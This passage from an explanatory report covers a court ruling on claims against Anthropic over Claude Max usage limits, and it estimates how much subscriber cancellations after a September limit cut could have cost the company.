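| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| California consumer law, Smith | Goes ahead |
| California consumer law, Kahn | Dismissed |
| California laws on unfair business practices and false advertising | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening limits during billing periods | Rejected |

The plaintiffs can amend the dismissed claims. The ruling does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone, because at this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. Courts rarely dismiss such consumer claims this early, since whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact. The court has not approved a class, so the plaintiffs do not yet represent other subscribers. As of early December, the November 6 order was the latest known step.

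In the ruling, Tse rejected the claim about tightening limits in the middle of a billing period, which is close to what happened to subscribers whose paid month included September 14. A lawsuit over the September cut would have to overcome that ruling and the published terms of the temporary increase, which had always given an end date.

Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the consumer law because he had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude Max for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people who reach a weekly limit are professional programmers, and that law may not protect them. The contract and misrepresentation claims did not fail on this ground.

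### How many subscribers left

Neither Anthropic nor any independent source has published a count of cancellations after the cut. Posts by people who say they left do not show how many others stayed or how many would have canceled anyway.

Revenue is also a poor guide to the cut's effect. Press reports put Anthropic's third-quarter sales at $16.8 billion, but only 17 of the quarter's 92 days came after the cut. If flat-price subscriptions brought in 20% of those sales, and subscribers who provided 5% of that income stopped paying on September 14, Anthropic would have lost about $31 million in the quarter, or 0.2% of its sales. Outsiders could not detect a loss of that size while sales were growing by billions of dollars each quarter. The actual loss would have been even smaller, because people who cancel have usually paid until the end of the month or year.

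If paddo is right that developers shift work between plans they already have, even a count of cancellations would leave out much of the response. A programmer who moves 25 units a week to Codex still pays Anthropic the full fee and costs it less to serve. Anthropic would lose money only if that programmer later found Codex good enough to drop from the $200 Claude plan to the $100 one. Detecting this would require figures on downgrades as well as cancellations, preferably for subscribers who used more than 125 units a week during the summer.
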